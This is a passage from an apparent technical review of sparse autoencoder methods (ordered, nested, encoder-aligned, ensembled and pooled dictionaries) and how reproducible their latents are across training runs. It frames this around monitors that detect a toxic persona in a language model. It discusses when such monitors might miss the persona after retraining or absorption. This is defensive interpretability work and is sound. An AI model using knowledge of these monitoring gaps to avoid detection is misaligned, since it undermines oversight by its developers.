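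The critique covers only one layer of one language model and one class of images (rabbits), all with default settings, and Brzozowski and Chung have a competing method. But the result for the shared start is hard to dismiss, because an ordinary SAE with no constraint showed the most agreement.

### Ordered latents

Exchanging two latents makes no difference to an ordinary SAE's loss. Wang and colleagues at MIT and the company Reticular (a different team from OpenAI's) removed this freedom with an ordered SAE. Its loss tests every initial stretch of the list of latents:

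loss = Σ pₗ ‖x − (z₁d₁ + … + zₗdₗ)‖²

The sum runs over all lengths l, and pₗ is the weight given to each. This trains the first latent to reconstruct as much as it can alone, the first two to do so together, and so on. This is the modified SAE that recovered the 100 synthetic directions much better than an ordinary one. Agreement between seeds improved less, from 0.57 to 0.66.

The team explains this with a theorem that does not hold as stated. According to the theorem, if the true dictionary satisfies the spark condition, the best ordered SAE returns exactly that dictionary, with the most frequent features first. Suppose each token contains one of two equally common features, whose directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8, and k = 1. Let the loss give equal weight to the error with the first latent alone and the error with both latents. With the true directions, the first latent misses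 half the tokens, so the error is 0.5 with the first latent alone and 0 with both, and the loss is 0.25. If the first latent instead points halfway between the features and fires on every token, both errors are 0.1, and so is the loss. The blend therefore has the lower ordered loss, for the same reason that blending lowers the loss in a dictionary with too few latents.

On Gemma 2 2B, the ordered SAE's first thousand or so latents agreed well between seeds, but agreement dropped sharply after that. Across the whole dictionary of 4,096 latents, agreement was lower than for the less strictly ordered SAEs in the comparison. On Pythia-70M, the ordered SAE's advantage over one of those designs ended after about 128 latents. The ordered SAE also had slightly worse reconstruction and takes more computation to train. A toxic character is probably rare in ordinary text, so its latent would tend to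 come late in the order, where the method helps least.

### Nested dictionaries

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) imposes a looser order on the latents to prevent absorption. Its SAE for Gemma 2 2B has 65,536 latents, and it is trained to reconstruct each activation from all of them and also from only the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. If a general sarcasm latent among the first 2,048 stopped firing on sarcastic advice, the loss would rise, because the reconstruction from those 2,048 could not use a narrower latent from later in the order.

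With 40 active latents, the SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter test, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. It needed one latent per letter on average, while BatchTopK needed three. It explained 70% of the variance, slightly less than BatchTopK's 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. Explanations of its latents scored about as well as those for BatchTopK, and it was better at isolating single concepts.

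Nesting still leaves some distortion, because it replaces absorption with a little hedging. In the example with sarcastic advice and fiction, suppose the first latent points exactly along s and forms the inner dictionary, with latents for a and f outside it. Tilting the first latent slightly towards a and f lowers the inner dictionary's error in proportion to the tilt. The full dictionary's error starts at zero and rises only with the square of the tilt, so a small enough tilt always lowers the total error. This is consistent with the synthetic test by Bussmann and colleagues, in which the nested SAE recovered the parent and child directions with only small overlaps.

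Reducing absorption should make a persona latent fire more reliably, but it does not necessarily make the latent reappear in another training run. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting does not guarantee the same features in every run. In the synthetic test with 100 directions, two nested designs scored 0.54 and 0.53 for agreement between seeds, slightly below the ordinary SAE. A related design, which trains one dictionary to work at several sparsity levels, looks more reproducible on GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 72% of its latents were stable and 3% unstable, compared with 52% and 10% for TopK. It explained slightly less of the variance than TopK, 87.6% compared with 89.2%.

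### Coupling the encoder to the decoder

Ordinary training lets a latent's encoder row and its decoder direction drift apart. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung fix their dot product at one by writing each encoder row as

wᵢ = vᵢ + dᵢ(1 − vᵢ · dᵢ)/‖dᵢ‖²

where training can choose vᵢ freely. If an activation consists only of direction dᵢ at some strength, the encoder then reads off exactly that strength, apart from the offsets. In ordinary SAEs, many latents have a dot product near one, but a second group lies near zero. Latents in the second group were less likely to turn up in another SAE, and their explanations tended to score worse.

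On Gemma 2 2B, aligned TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents agreed better between seeds than ordinary ones throughout training. Unlike the archetypal runs, they did not need a shared starting dictionary. The method also improved reconstruction and left almost no dead latents (ones that never fire), whereas about 20% were dead in ordinary ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents. Results were mixed on a test of removing a spurious gender signal from a profession classifier. On Gemma, ordinary training did slightly better with up to about 110 active latents, and aligned training did better above that. An older, stricter rule that forces the encoder and decoder to be identical made reconstruction worse.

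Brzozowski and Chung say their constraint stops runs with different seeds from learning different but equally valid dictionaries. The constraint can't do this in general, because it doesn't limit the decoder directions. In the circle example, the four latents can rotate to any angle while each encoder row stays equal to its decoder direction, and the dot product of the two is one at every angle. The improvement probably comes from easier training. Some of it could come from having fewer dead latents, since a latent that never fires is unlikely to end up near a counterpart in another run.

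### Pooling several runs

A team can also leave the training objective alone and combine its results. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, trained eight SAEs from different seeds and averaged their reconstructions. This is equivalent to one dictionary with eight times as many latents, each active at an eighth of its strength. In a second version, called boosting, each SAE learns to reconstruct the error left by the ones before it. They compared both with a single SAE of the same total size:

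| | Agreement, Gemma 2 2B | Variance explained | Agreement, Pythia-160M | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one large SAE | 0.27 | 94.8% | 0.20 | 98.7% |
| average of eight | 0.63 | 97.4% | 0.73 | 92.9% |
| boosting | 0.58 | 99.5% | 0.68 | 99.8% |

The agreement figures make the ensembles look more reproducible than they are. Gadgil and colleagues ran each method five times and scored each latent by its closest match anywhere in the other four runs. A latent in an averaged ensemble could match one in any of 32 separately trained SAEs, but a latent in the large SAE could match one in only four. If 10% of SAEs contain a given feature, the chance of at least one match is 97% with 32 SAEs and 34% with four. Averaging doesn't change any individual latent, so it can't make one more likely to reappear in another SAE.

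Eight SAEs also take more compute to train, and boosting has to train them one after another. The averaged ensemble contains near-copies of many latents, which can make a concept harder to remove. On the test with gender and professions, removing 20 latents worked less well in the ensemble than in the large SAE for all four pairs of professions, probably because other copies remained. Suppressing a toxic persona in such an ensemble could require finding up to eight versions of it.

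Gerasimov and colleagues used repeated training runs to select the latents that reappear most often. They pooled the latents of up to 96 SAEs for GPT-2 and dropped any whose direction had a similarity of 0.7 or more with one already in the pool. They then built a new SAE from the 16,384 remaining latents with the highest reappearance rates and trained it briefly, on about two million tokens. This SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. An SAE built from the latents that reappeared least often did worse than one that started from random directions and trained on the same number of tokens.

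| Benchmark | Ordinary TopK | Pooled dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| detecting a concept with one latent | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| explanation score | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| removing a spurious signal | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| removing one concept and sparing others | 0.107 | 0.090 |

This is the best result so far for combining reproducibility with accuracy. Gerasimov and colleagues also tried changing the loss to give more weight to directions in which activations vary little, but this reduced instability only by substantially lowering the variance explained. However, the brief training moved some of the pooled latents towards directions that reappear less often. Unstable directions evidently help reconstruction, so longer training might undo more of the selection. Selection could also discard a persona latent that appears in only some runs, even if it detects the persona well. Pooling just eight runs of an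 SAE like the one for GPT-4o would require about 1.1 trillion training tokens.

### When the method forces the agreement

If a team fixes the seed, the order of the data and the software, every run performs the same calculation, so all latents match with a similarity of 1, including those that no other seed would produce. Even two untrained SAEs with the same seed would match perfectly, so this agreement is not evidence about the language model. A training rule can produce the same kind of agreement less visibly. In the circle example, requiring the first latent to point at 0° would make every run return the same four directions. Another team could choose 30° and get equally consistent results with different latents.

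Wang and colleagues trained pairs of ordered SAEs for Pythia-70M on two different collections of text. When the two SAEs in a pair started from the same seed, their latents were in nearly the same order after training. Their average similarity was about 0.8 over the whole dictionary, higher than for pairs with different seeds. The team suspects that training hardly moves the later latents, and found that the order of these latents changed little during training. Much of the agreement therefore existed before training.

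Forced agreement is not always arbitrary, though. Sparsity is itself a constraint, and without it no large dictionary would be unique. Fel and colleagues cite theorems showing that an autoencoder is not guaranteed to recover the true factors unless its built-in assumptions match how the data arose. A constraint that matches can rule out the wrong solutions and leave the right one.

The archetypal constraint can single out the true pair of directions in the toxicity and sarcasm example. With k = 2, the pair (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) reconstructed every activation as accurately as the true pair. No activation contains a negative amount of toxicity or sarcasm, so these directions lie outside the data and the constraint excludes them. If some tokens are purely toxic and others purely sarcastic, only the true pair, (1, 0) and (0, 1), remains.

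The same constraint fails if toxicity never occurs without at least as much sarcasm. The data then lie between (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1), and every run has to return those two directions, so the constraint excludes the true toxicity direction. A persona may well have the same problem, because a toxic character appears only where someone is speaking.

Agreement between runs can't distinguish these two cases, so a constraint needs support from tests on data with known factors. Fel and colleagues ran such a test with collages of four objects. They trained SAEs on an image model's responses to the collages and checked whether each kind of object had its own latent. On DINOv2, the archetypal SAE scored 0.94 and the TopK SAE scored 0.81. Always answering that the object is absent would score about 0.71 if the twelve sets contained 9 to 20 kinds of object and each kind appeared equally often. The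 shared start can't inflate this score the way it inflates agreement between runs, because the score compares latents with the objects. Success on data with known factors may not carry over to a language model, however. The identifiable SAE of Nelson and colleagues was almost perfectly reproducible on synthetic data, but on Pythia it was less reproducible than an ordinary SAE.

### Choosing a method

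If a persona monitor has to keep working after its SAE is retrained, forcing the old and new SAEs to agree is acceptable, because the monitor only needs to find the same latent again, whether or not that latent is the only possible one. The simplest way to do this is to initialize each new SAE from the old dictionary. In Brzozowski and Chung's experiments, shared initialization gave the highest agreement with little loss of accuracy. Nested training would address a different risk, that a narrower latent absorbs the persona and the monitor fails to detect it. The monitor's owner would still have to repeat the detection tests after every retraining, especially if the language model has also changed.

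To claim that a persona direction is part of the model's structure, a researcher should train SAEs from independent seeds and leave the decoder directions free. Aligned training qualifies, since it constrains only the encoder. The claim should rest on how often the latent reappears in these runs, measured before any pooling or selection. Any added constraint should have a justification other than the agreement it produces, and the researcher should vary the choices it leaves open. For an archetypal SAE, this means computing new cluster centres from different text for each run, and for a nested SAE, changing the sizes of the inner dictionaries.
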